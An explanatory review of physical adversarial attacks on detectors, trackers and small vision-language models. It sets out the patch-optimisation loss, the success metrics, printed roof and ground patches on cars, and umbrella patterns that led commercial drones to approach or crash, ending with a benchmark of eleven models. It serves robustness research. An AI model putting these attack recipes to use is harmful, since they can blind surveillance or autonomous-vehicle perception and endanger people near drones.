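# How large pretrained vision models and small task-specific detectors withstand physical adversarial attacks

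## What a physical attack is and which models are compared

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and drawing a box around each one. Cars, robots and surveillance cameras depend on it, and nearly all current detectors are neural networks. Researchers have studied a weakness of these networks for more than a decade. Anyone who can calculate how the output depends on the pixels can also calculate a change to the pixels that makes the output wrong.

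A digital attack alters the image data, while a physical attack alters the scene the camera records, using a printed sign, a shirt or a coat of paint. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), whose *RAUCA* method paints cars so that detectors miss them, consider physical attacks more practical because reaching a model's input directly often means getting past a system's authentication. Physical attacks are also harder, because the pattern has to keep working as distance, viewpoint, light and weather change.

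In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) use "physical" to describe the attacker's situation. They state openly that their test was digital. They pasted every pattern into photographs with software and printed none of them.

### How each family produces a box

A closed-set detector draws boxes around objects from a fixed list of classes. Most YOLO models are of this type. A backbone turns pixels into features, a neck combines features from several scales, and a head predicts the boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, the model's dense head outputs four numbers for a box and one score for every class on the list at each of 8,400 locations. The operator sets a confidence threshold, often 0.5, and the software discards every box that scores lower.

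An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever the user names in a text prompt, such as "person", instead of using a fixed list of classes. It scores regions of the image by how well they match the text. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model of this kind that appears most often in robustness tests. One network extracts image features at more than 10,000 positions, another extracts features for up to 256 pieces of text, and several layers let the two sets of features influence each other. The model then keeps the 900 image positions whose features have the largest dot product with any piece of the text, and refines them into boxes. Each box's score for a word is the dot product of their features.

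YOLO-World does something similar with less computation. It encodes the class names in advance with the text half of CLIP (a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions), then compares image regions with the stored result. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) describes its pretraining data as a mixture of detection data, phrases tied to image regions, and image-text pairs. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) points out that YOLO-World cannot match separate words to attributes, locations or relations between objects, because it encodes each expression as a single feature.

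A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as input and answers in text. It can usually write the coordinates of a box when asked for one. *LOCUS* (2026) distinguishes models that write the coordinates as plain numbers from models that use special location tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so a box edge halfway across the image is written as 500. *PaliGemma* (2024) instead describes adding 1,024 location tokens to the model's vocabulary, each standing for a narrow strip of the image. In both cases the answer ordinarily comes without a confidence score, so an operator has no threshold to set.

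The table gives typical model sizes in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The counts for YOLO models other than YOLO-World come from Jocher and colleagues, those for Grounding DINO from Liu and colleagues, and the rest from Liang and colleagues.

| Family | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set detector | YOLO26, five sizes | 2.4 to 55.7 million |
| Open-vocabulary detector | YOLOE-26, smallest size | 3.9 million |
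| Open-vocabulary detector | YOLO-World | 76 million |
| Open-vocabulary detector | Grounding DINO, two sizes | 172 and 341 million |
| VLM | MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 1.3 billion |
| VLM | Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion |
| VLM | LFM2.5-VL-3B | 3.1 billion |

Liang and colleagues chose these small VLMs because they might run on a device in the field. The largest VLMs have trillions of parameters.

The difference between "pretrained" and "task-specific" models is one of degree, and it is mixed with differences in size and output format. The open-vocabulary detector YOLOE-26 starts from the finished weights of YOLO26, a closed-set detector, and replaces the fixed class scores with matches to text. YOLO26 also had some broad training, since Jocher and colleagues pretrained every size of it on Objects365, a large collection of labelled boxes, before fine-tuning it (training it further) on COCO, the standard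 test set of everyday photographs.

### Scoring a box

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted box matches the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, a prediction of the same size shifted 25 pixels sideways shares 15,000 pixels with the true box out of 25,000 covered, an IoU of 0.60. A 40-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.43. Most tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so only the first prediction would count.

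Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance over all confidence thresholds, for one class and at a stated IoU. Lowering the confidence threshold yields more real objects but also more false boxes, and AP is high when a detector finds nearly all the real objects before it produces many false boxes. The usual COCO figure also averages over all classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. AP requires boxes ranked by confidence, so it is hard to apply to a VLM that outputs a single box without a score.

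### What "zero-shot" does and does not mean

Large models are often tested "zero-shot" in these comparisons, meaning without training on labelled examples of the task. They have usually still seen the kinds of things they are tested on.

In a footnote, Liu and colleagues give their own definition of zero-shot, which requires only that training did not use the training split of the test dataset. Other pictures of the same classes are allowed, and the training data had many, because Objects365 covers nearly all the classes in COCO. As a baseline, they tested DINO, a closed-set detector with no text input, after training on Objects365 alone. It reached 46.2 AP on COCO once they had mapped the classes of one dataset onto the other. Grounding DINO reached 46.7 with the same data and the same type of backbone, so adding language improved the score by half a point.

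Exposure to the dataset itself matters far more. When Liu and colleagues added COCO to the pretraining mixture of the smaller Grounding DINO, its COCO score without separate fine-tuning rose from 48.5 to 56.1. They note that a comparable figure for the larger version is not a real zero-shot result, but a reader who sees only a later model's headline score may get no such warning.

Scores are lower on less familiar classes. On LVIS, which has more than 1,000 categories, the smaller model without caption data scored 32.2 AP on frequent categories and 14.4 on rare ones. On a collection of more than 35 specialised datasets, it averaged 20.0 zero-shot and 70.7 after full training on them. A pretrained model's training covers the class "person" about as well as a small detector's, and probably better, so good zero-shot results on people are unsurprising. Similar results can't be assumed for an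 armoured vehicle under netting.

The model families are also linked through training data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes using Grounding DINO and an earlier Qwen model to automatically label images with training boxes for Qwen3-VL. A VLM and an open-vocabulary detector may therefore share some tendencies, which weakens any argument that treats their results as independent evidence.

### Early history

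Researchers had already fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and sign recognition with stickers when *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first pattern that worked in arbitrary scenes. It targeted an image classifier, a model that names the content of a whole picture without drawing boxes around objects. The classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but with a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues thought the sticker worked because it was more conspicuous to the network than any real object, so they expected a detector to report a toaster where the sticker lay and process the rest of the picture normally.

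That expectation concerned a patch designed to look like a toaster. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch to hide a person from YOLOv2, a closed-set detector of the time. The person held the patch, which was about 40 cm square, in front of the body. With the patch pasted into pedestrian photographs, the share of people that the detector found fell from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% by construction, because the detector's own output on the clean photographs served as the answer key. The researchers also filmed a printed copy and reported that it worked well when held in the right place, but they gave no count for the filmed trials.

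Work on vehicles began at about the same time. Zhou and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues (2019) with the first experiments on car camouflage in a 3D simulator. Gradients could not pass through the simulator, so Zhang's group trained a second network to approximate the rendering and detection together, and optimised the paint against that network. Wu and colleagues (2020) searched for a pattern with a genetic algorithm, then tiled it over the vehicle. From 2021 on, neural renderers let researchers directly calculate how each spot of paint affects the detector's score.

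### How an attacker optimises a patch

The recipe of 2019 is still in use. The attacker leaves the model's weights alone and treats the pixels of the patch as the thing to train. With the average over random conditions written out, the best patch $\hat{p}$ is the one that minimises

$$L(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_s(A(p,x,t))\big] + \alpha L_{nps}(p) + \beta L_{tv}(p).$$

Here $A(p,x,t)$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in after a random change $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many photographs and changes. Liang and colleagues, for example, rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees in either direction and varied the brightness by up to 10%. Without this averaging, the optimiser could produce a pattern that works for one exact arrangement of pixels but fails when the wearer leans.

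The suppression term $L_s$ is the model's output for the target. In a closed-set detector, it can be the highest person score among all proposed boxes. The highest score is the right choice because a detector proposes several overlapping boxes for one person, and the person is still detected if any of those boxes remains. Other model families need different versions of this term.

The printability term $L_{nps}$ measures how far each pixel of the patch is from the nearest colour that a printer can reproduce. The smoothness term $L_{tv}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for fine noise, which a camera would blur away at a distance. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight these two terms. Liang and colleagues set both to 0.01, which is low enough for the attack to keep most of its strength.

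In an invented example, a detector reports a person with a confidence of 0.90, and the threshold is 0.5. The attacker starts with a plain gray square, for which both side terms are zero, and tracks three views of the same scene.

| Stage | Upright | Tilted 15° | Dimmer | Average | $L_{nps}$ | $L_{tv}$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray square | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
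| Midway | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.485 |
| End | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.358 |

At each step, the software calculates which small change to each pixel of the patch would lower the total, then applies all the changes together. Midway, the average confidence is below the threshold, but the detector still finds the person in the dimmer view. By the end, it fails to detect the person in all three views. The side terms have grown because a pattern that works is busier than a gray square, but at a weight of 0.01 they add little to the total.

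The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the model fails. In the example, it is two in three midway and three in three at the end. A patch that lowered the score for every view to 0.52 would have had an ASR of zero, even though it had achieved most of the reduction needed to make the model fail.

A raw ASR also counts failures that have little to do with how the patch was optimised. In the 2019 pedestrian test, a patch of random noise lowered the share of people detected to 87.14% by covering part of each person. Liang and colleagues guard against this with a conditional rate (cASR), which counts only images that the model gets right when a gray patch of the same size is in the same place.

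The choice of suppression term $L_s$ can bias a comparison between models. Thys and colleagues tried several terms on the same detector and photographs. Minimising the score for whether an object is present gave the 26.46% above, while minimising the score for the class "person" left 77.58% of the people detected. If an experimenter picks a poor suppression term for a VLM and a good one for a YOLO model, the VLM will look robust.

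### Patches, camouflage and the model an attack was made for

An adversarial patch is a printable region optimised to make a model fail when the patch appears in the scene. It works best from the front because it is flat. Adversarial camouflage is an optimised texture that covers a whole object, such as a car or a garment, and has to work from many angles. Ordinary camouflage is paint, netting or foliage not optimised against any model.

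Appearance is a poor guide to whether clothing carries an optimised attack or is merely unusual. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) optimised clothing patterns while constraining them to resemble natural images, so that a passer-by would take them for printed fabric. For comparison, they dressed some of their virtual figures in army camouflage with a pilot's cap and snow goggles, an outfit that would attract more attention but involves no optimisation. When ordinary camouflage defeats a detector, the likely cause is distribution shift, which means that the images in use differ from the training images. More varied training images may fix that problem, but they will not necessarily fix a weakness found by an optimiser.

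For optimised patterns, it matters which model the attacker optimised against. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under test and uses its gradients to optimise the pattern. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the pattern on one model and uses it against another. The early camouflage work on vehicles falls between the two, because it targeted the model under test without access to its gradients.

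Transfer is unreliable even between small models. Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a commercial recognition app and had some success, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, another closed-set detector with a different design. Liang and colleagues' tests included photographs of people in shirts with patterns that other researchers had optimised against older detectors. All eleven models still found at least 95% of the wearers, and the two small YOLO models found every one.

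If a patch made for a YOLO model fails against a VLM, that by itself is weak evidence that pretraining improves robustness, because the patch might also have failed against a different YOLO model. A transfer test therefore needs a second small detector as a control, and a white-box result for one family cannot be fairly compared with a transfer result for the other.

### Two expectations

There is a reasonable argument that large pretrained models should hold up better. A detector trained on a few classes needs only the cues that separate those classes in its training images, and local texture may be enough. A model trained on many kinds of photographs, drawings and captions of people should also have learned to use the outline of the body, the head and limbs, and surroundings such as pavement. A printed patch on the chest cannot hide all of these cues. If this argument is right, the advantage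 should shrink when fine-tuning on a narrow dataset teaches the model to rely on fewer cues.

The opposite expectation is based on how the attack is computed. The suppression term needs gradients from the output back to the pixels, and all three families provide them. If a model uses outline and context, the optimiser will search for a pattern that disrupts how it uses them. Pretraining on ordinary pictures does nothing specific to prevent this, unlike adversarial training, which puts attacked images into the training data. A larger model may even have more to attack. Liang and colleagues describe VLMs as exposed both to optimised pixels, as vision models are, and to hostile text, as language models are. They cite earlier work in which CLIP-style encoders classified an object by the words written on it.

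## Printed patches against small detectors

Any claim that large models resist physical attacks better depends on how much those attacks hurt small models. Most published figures for small models come from patterns pasted into images with software. Printing and photographing a pattern usually weakens it, but the amount varies widely. Printed sheets on car roofs in one street kept nearly all their effect, while patches that volunteers photographed in public places lost most of theirs.

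### Patterns on and around a car

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, an older closed-set detector, after fine-tuning it on overhead images of cars. Every attack was white-box, and the detector had no adversarial training.

The study compared three patch placements. The ON patch is a single 1,189 by 841 mm sheet on the car's roof. The OFF patch is three strips on the ground around the car, each 3,200 by 200 mm. OFF-Side uses two strips, one along each side. Ground strips would suit an attacker who doesn't want to alter the car, because the driver can park between them.

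YOLOv3 gives every box an objectness score, its estimate of whether the box contains any object at all. The optimiser lowers the highest such score in the image. Two metrics describe the result:

$$\mathrm{AORR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\hat{s}_i}{s_i},\qquad \mathrm{OSR}=\frac{\text{mean score over frames with the patch}}{\text{mean score over frames without it}}$$

The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is for digital tests. It compares each car's score $s_i$ with its score $\hat{s}_i$ in the same image after software adds the patch. Nobody can film the same frame twice outdoors, so the objectness score ratio (OSR) compares the average score with the patch to the average score without it. If a patch lowers a car's score from 0.90 to 0.18, the AORR is 80% and the OSR is 0.20. A strong attack has a high AORR and a low OSR.

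Woo and Lee's digital results also include AP, which was 56.22 on the images without patches.

| Placement | AORR, optimised | AORR, random pattern | AP, optimised | AP, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98 | 20.01 |
| OFF | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46 | 27.28 |
| OFF-Side | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85 | 39.65 |

The OFF patch was clearly the strongest by AORR. Even without any optimisation, a sheet with a random pattern on the roof reduced AP from 56 to 20.

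The placements rank differently by AP, with the roof sheet slightly ahead of the OFF strips. AP also depends on false and misplaced boxes, so it may not change in step with objectness. The two metrics also give different results for weather. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation does not help, because it lowered AORR for all three placements. But in their AP figures, the patches optimised with simulated weather reduced AP further in all three placements (to 4.10, against 5.98 without it, for the roof sheet).

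The outdoor results in this comparison come from an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed ON and OFF patches on coated paper and tested them with three cars. They filmed one street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites this paper and has the same ratios and frame totals, so it reports the same experiment. Neither team tested OFF-Side outdoors.

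In the street, the roof (ON) patch gave OSRs between 0.197 and 0.343, a reduction of roughly 66 to 80%. Du and colleagues had measured a 71.2% reduction digitally, so the patch lost almost no effectiveness when printed. The OFF strips did much worse, with an OSR of 0.429 on a grey car and 0.748 on a white one. Those are reductions of about 57% and 25%, against 81.4% in the digital test. Roof patches on the same two cars, also parked in the sun, gave OSRs of 0.251 and 0.285.

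Woo and Lee attribute the changed ranking to alignment. The OFF strips work by disturbing the detector's use of the surroundings, and software can place them perfectly every time. Outdoors, small placement errors, a different viewpoint or a partly hidden strip all change how the pattern lines up with the car. A roof sheet moves with the car and stays visible. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it, for instance by deliberately misplacing the strips digitally. Width may also matter, since each strip is only 20 cm across and its details would blur sooner than the roof sheet's.

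The outdoor evidence is thin, with only two measurements of OFF strips and no random-pattern control. Without that control, part of the roof sheet's effect may come from covering the roof. The range of 0.197 to 0.343 leaves out the car park, where roof sheets gave ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 on three cars. At a ratio of 0.746, a car that normally scores 0.90 would average 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually find it.

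### Patches that volunteers photographed

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) used less controlled conditions to measure how much effectiveness patches lose when printed. They optimised 60 patches against three closed-set detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), printed each about 25 cm across, and gave them to 20 volunteers with phones. The volunteers took 1,011 photographs in public places, choosing their own distances and angles.

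These patches are meant to create false detections rather than hide real objects. Each one should make the detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase, where the patch lies. Braunegg and colleagues counted a success when the detector drew a box over the patch with a confidence above 0.30. The table gives, for each detector, the success rate of the patches made for it.

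| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, printed | Any object, digital | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

By the stricter count, printing removed between two thirds and nine tenths of the effect. Some of that loss came from the patches being smaller in the photographs. They generally filled about 2% of the image, compared with 5 to 25% in the digital test, and Braunegg and colleagues found that larger patches work better. The "any object" columns also call for caution, because the detectors often reported a kite when shown a square patch and a doughnut when shown a round one, and might have done the same with a plain piece of card.

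Small detectors also differed widely from one another in the photographs. Whichever detector a patch was made for, Faster R-CNN reported some object on 33 to 43% of the patches and SSD on only 15 to 20%. Patches made for SSD even produced their intended object more often on Faster R-CNN (14%) than on SSD itself (6%). Because of these differences, a large model's lead over a single small detector is weak evidence that it withstands patches better than small detectors in general.

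Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026) used these photographs to compare two newer closed-set detectors in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*. YOLO11m is a convolutional network, which builds up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. RT-DETR-50 adds transformer layers, which let distant parts of the image influence each other. At two IoU settings, mean AP was 0.15 and 0.12 for YOLO11m and 0.17 and 0.13 for RT-DETR-50. Wang and colleagues also counted 123 misclassifications and 1,052 "robust detections" for YOLO11m, against 406 and 1,417 for RT-DETR-50. They interpret this as a trade-off in which the transformer keeps recognising more objects and the convolutional network mislabels fewer.

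These scores are much lower than the usual COCO results, but they can't show how much harm the patches did. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so the dataset has no clean picture of the same scene for comparison. If RT-DETR-50 would also have led by 0.02 on clean pictures, the patches affected both models equally. Braunegg and colleagues also labeled only the patches, not the ordinary objects around them. Scoring a detector on ordinary objects therefore requires extra labels, and a score against the patch boxes would rise when the detector responded to the patch.

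The counts also don't show which model is more robust. RT-DETR-50 had more misclassifications and more robust detections, as one would expect of a model that simply draws more boxes. The patches target three older detectors, so the test only measures how well the attacks transfer to these two models.

### A printed umbrella and three drones

The best evidence that a printed pattern can affect a commercial product comes from tracking drones. In *FlyTrap*, accepted at the NDSS security conference for 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas and pointed the umbrellas at drones that were following a person. These drones use trackers rather than detectors. A tracker starts from one picture of its target and looks for the same thing in every later frame.

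The attack exploits the way such a drone keeps its distance. The drone flies so that the box around the target stays the size it was at the start. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer to make up for it. The pattern on the umbrella makes the tracker settle on a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. For a simple camera model, Xie and colleagues show that the drone stops at

$$d=\lambda\, r\, d_0,$$

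where $d_0$ is the starting distance, $\lambda$ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and $r$ is the size of the shrunken box relative to the umbrella. Suppose the umbrella is two thirds as long as the person is tall and the tracker's box covers half its length. A drone that started at 12 m would then come in to 4 m.

In the laboratory, Xie and colleagues attacked four trackers, MixFormer and three versions of SiamRPN. Their main score is the share of video frames in which the tracker gives a confident, sufficiently small box inside the umbrella, averaged over many thresholds. A basic optimised pattern scored 33.9%, no better than an unoptimised photograph of the person printed on the umbrella (36.0%). A "progressive" version scored 53.6%. The researchers simulated the drone's approach and optimised this version to keep shrinking the box as the camera came nearer.

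They also printed the patterns and tested them with a drone, which an operator carried by hand towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. The two progressive patterns brought the drone within half a metre of the umbrella in every trial, while the basic ones never did. All the patterns brought it within 9 m every time, but this result is less impressive because the trials began 6 to 12 m away, so some started within that distance.

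The patterns transferred poorly between the laboratory trackers. A basic pattern optimised on one tracker scored 13.1% on average against the others. Progressive refinement strengthened the white-box attack but reduced the average transfer score to 4.0%. The most transferable pattern, a basic one made for MixFormer, averaged 18.2%.

The same MixFormer pattern was the only one that worked on commercial drones, whose software the researchers could not inspect. They flew each of three models ten times:

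- The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 m. It came within 9 m in 60% of flights, close enough for a net gun, and within 6 m in 30%. It never crashed.
- The DJI Neo, which follows at about 2 m by default, crashed in 60% of flights.
- The HoverAir X1, which also follows at about 2 m, crashed in 80%.

Xie and colleagues checked that the umbrella alone was not responsible. None of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests. Another pattern with a similar distribution of colours also failed, so colour alone doesn't explain the result.

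A drone that follows the successful pattern may instead be responding to a picture of a person, as it might to a figure on a poster. The pattern looks like a standing human, and the researchers themselves suggest that this is why it transfers. The printed photograph would have been a useful control. It did as well as the basic patterns in the laboratory, but Xie and colleagues did not report trying it on the commercial drones. The danger to the drone is the same either way, but if the photograph also worked, the result would be less informative about optimised patterns and more informative about how trackers treat pictures of people.

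### Distance, angle, light and colour

In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh studied why printed patches against YOLO models often work less well than expected. They set up an indoor scene with a few objects, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket, and added a patch meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting anything nearby. They then changed one condition at a time, first in the room and then again with software.

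A patch's size in the image matters most. Schack and colleagues found that a patch 30% as wide as the image suppressed far more detections than one 12% as wide. APRICOT's patches, which were small and weak, fit this pattern. Schack and colleagues' patch also lost its effect when they put it more than about 400 pixels from the object. Distance from the camera matters mainly because it reduces the patch's size and resolution in the image, so a better camera can help the attacker. Xie and colleagues' umbrellas, filmed in 4K, worked well up to 20 m, and some still worked at 30 or 40 m.

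Viewing angle also affects these attacks, though an attacker can prepare for it. Schack and colleagues' patch lost little effectiveness when tilted by up to 40 degrees, but it stopped working when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane. Xie and colleagues optimised their umbrella patterns for aiming errors of only 5 degrees. In simulation, the patterns tolerated errors of about 10 degrees and were clearly weaker at 30. A person who can see the drone can usually aim an umbrella well enough, whereas a patch on a wall has to work from wherever the camera is.

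Lighting has little effect on the patches until it becomes extreme. Du and colleagues measured almost the same ratio for a grey car in sun (0.251) and in shade (0.255), and their roof patch on a white car worked somewhat better in shade. Schack and colleagues found that dimming the room hardly mattered, but the patch stopped working once the image became so bright that the camera recorded parts of it as plain white. They had fixed the camera's exposure, and a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically would overexpose the image less often.

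Coloured light weakened the printed patch more in reality than in software simulation. Under one coloured lamp, YOLOv3 still reached a mean AP of 0.40 with the printed patch in view. With the researchers' closest software match to that lamp, the AP was only 0.14, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the attack. The digital patch also remained fully effective under simulated brightness levels at which the printed one failed. The small brightness changes in a digital-only benchmark, such as Liang and colleagues' test of eleven models, are therefore a weak substitute for real lighting.

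Print colour seems to matter least. When Schack and colleagues used software to reduce the number of colours in the image, the patch stayed about as effective. But the evidence on print colour is indirect, because none of these experiments printed the same pattern with different inks or on different papers.

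## Eleven models, each attacked with its own patch

A digital test lets an experimenter optimise a separate patch against each model under the same conditions, though it can't measure how much of its effect a patch loses when printed. Liang and colleagues did this for eleven models, and their benchmark is the most direct comparison available between large pretrained models and small detectors.

### One recipe with three suppression terms

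The closed-set detectors were YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2, which uses transformer layers. The open-vocabulary detectors were YOLO-World and two sizes of Grounding DINO, Tiny and Base. The five VLMs, each with at most 4 billion parameters, were MiniCPM-V 4.6, InternVL3-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B, PaliGemma 2-3B and LFM2.5-VL-3B.

The researchers took photographs from COCO, PASCAL VOC (an older collection of everyday scenes) and AdvT-Shirt-1K, the set of people in patterned shirts that no longer fool current models. They kept only images with one person, because a VLM usually returns a single box and with two people the right answer would be ambiguous. They optimised the patches on 1,324 of these images and tested them on another 331. To test the same patches under distribution shift, they also used 999 daytime street images from the Waymo Open Dataset, which self-driving cars recorded.

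Software pasted each square patch onto the centre of the person. Each side of the patch was half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. In a box 100 pixels wide and 250 high, the patch is 50 pixels square and covers a tenth of the area. The head and limbs stay visible. Every patch was trained at the same learning rate for 500 passes over the training images.

The printability and smoothness terms were also the same for every model. Only the suppression term changed:

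$$L_s=\begin{cases}\max_k z_k & \text{closed-set detector}\\[2pt] \max_k \mathrm{sim}(r_k,t) & \text{open-vocabulary detector}\\[2pt] \log p_\theta(b\mid q) & \text{VLM}\end{cases}$$

For a closed-set detector, $z_k$ is the confidence that proposed box $k$ contains a person. For an open-vocabulary detector, the term is the similarity between an image region $r_k$ and the text $t$, here "person". For a VLM, $p_\theta(b\mid q)$ is the probability that the model, given the prompt $q$, produces the token $b$ that opens the person's box. All eleven attacks are white-box. The finished patches for detectors are full of fine texture, while those for VLMs contain shapes that resemble text.

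### Separating the pattern from the square it covers

A person counts as found if any box the model outputs has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. For detectors, the researchers considered only "person" boxes above a confidence threshold of 0.5 for closed-set models and 0.3 for open-vocabulary models. For VLMs, they considered every box in the answer and counted a malformed answer as a failure.

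The conditional attack success rate (cASR) leaves out failures that a plain gray square of the same size and position also causes. Let $G$ be the set of images on which the model finds the person despite the gray square. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the model fails on image $i$ once the optimised patch replaces the gray one, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i .$$

Here is an invented example with two detectors and 100 photographs.

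| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People found with the gray square | 80 | 60 |
| Of those, still found with the optimised patch | 28 | 54 |
| Found with the optimised patch but not the gray square | 2 | 0 |
| Raw ASR | 70% | 46% |
| Raw ASR minus the gray square's failure rate | 50% | 6% |
| cASR | 65% | 10% |

Detector B's raw ASR is about two thirds of detector A's. Most of B's failures, though, come from the patch covering part of the image, and the pattern itself causes failures in only 6 of the 60 cases that B still gets right with the gray square. Subtracting the gray square's failures from the patch's would understate the attack on A, because the pattern cannot add a failure on an image that already fails with the gray square.

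Liang and colleagues add that the gray square hurts precise models the most. A box that fits the whole body tightly may shrink or split when something covers the middle, while a loose box still overlaps enough to count as a detection. Raw ASR would therefore make models that draw accurate boxes look less robust.

The correction gives each model its own set $G$, so two models' rates no longer describe the same photographs. A model that often fails under the gray square is scored only on its easier images. The gray square may not be neutral either. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), a comparison of 28 detectors, suggests that training may accidentally make networks sensitive to particular grayscale patches, although other studies, such as *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), have used the gray square as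 a baseline.

### The results by model size

The table lists the models from most to least vulnerable on the 331 test photographs.

| Model | Family | Parameters | cASR, test photographs | cASR, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Closed-set | 9.5 million | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s | Closed-set | 9.5 million | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 172.3 million | 63.6% | 62.1% |
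| RT-DETRv2 | Closed-set | 20.2 million | 61.9% | 80.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 2.1 billion | 57.7% | 35.4% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 3.0 billion | 55.2% | 15.4% |
| Grounding DINO-Base | Open-vocabulary | 232.8 million | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 2.1 billion | 20.1% | 39.7% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 76.2 million | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 3.1 billion | 14.3% | 5.8% |
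| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 1.3 billion | 9.2% | 9.6% |

The robustness of these models does not follow their size. InternVL3-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B both have 2.1 billion parameters, but the patch attacks succeeded in 58% of cases on InternVL3-2B and 20% on Qwen3-VL-2B. The smallest VLM was the hardest to fool. YOLO-World did three times better than PaliGemma 2, which is about forty times larger.

The bigger models still loosely tend to do better. The six detectors average 57.0% and the five VLMs 31.3%. But that gap comes entirely from three VLMs, MiniCPM-V, LFM2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, which share a way of writing boxes that makes the attack less likely to succeed. The other two, InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2, average 56.5%, almost the same as the detectors. Liang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mostly on the individual model and not on its family, which seems fair given these numbers.

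The models differed most on the AdvT-Shirt photographs, where the patches succeeded in every case against both YOLO detectors and InternVL3 and in 97.6% of cases against PaliGemma 2, but in only 2.5% against YOLO-World and MiniCPM-V. The test set had only 41 of these photographs, so one image moves a rate by more than two points. Even on the full set of 331, chance can shift a rate near 60% by about five points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The broad ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the patch's side from a quarter of the person's width to the full width.

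These results don't cover the largest models. They show no clear trend between 1.3 and 3.1 billion parameters, so they give no basis for predicting whether a VLM with hundreds of billions of parameters would have a higher or lower rate, even though it may have a better image encoder and far more training data.

### Two close pairs

The comparison most favourable to pretraining is between YOLO-World, at 18.2%, and YOLO11s, at 78.3%. The two models are more alike than their parameter counts suggest. *YOLO-World* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 million parameters for the smallest version, or 77 million with its text encoder. The benchmarked model has 76.2 million, so it is probably the smallest version, with most of its parameters in the text encoder, which does not process the photograph. The part that processes the photograph is close in size to YOLO11s and derives from YOLOv8,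 an earlier detector in the same line.

The choice of threshold can't explain the gap. Liang and colleagues repeated the test at several thresholds, and YOLO11s still failed on 67.2% of cases at a very permissive 0.1, while YOLO-World failed on only 23.1% at 0.4, the strictest they tried for it.

Pretraining on broad data may help protect YOLO-World, but it can't be the whole explanation, because similar data did not protect other models. Cheng and colleagues trained the small YOLO-World on Objects365 and about 770,000 images with phrases tied to regions, leaving out COCO's images. YOLO26s also trained on Objects365, before its fine-tuning on COCO, and failed on 65.3%. Liu and colleagues report that Grounding DINO's pretraining included the same detection data and the same collections of phrases, yet the two versions in the benchmark failed on 63.6% and 54.9%.

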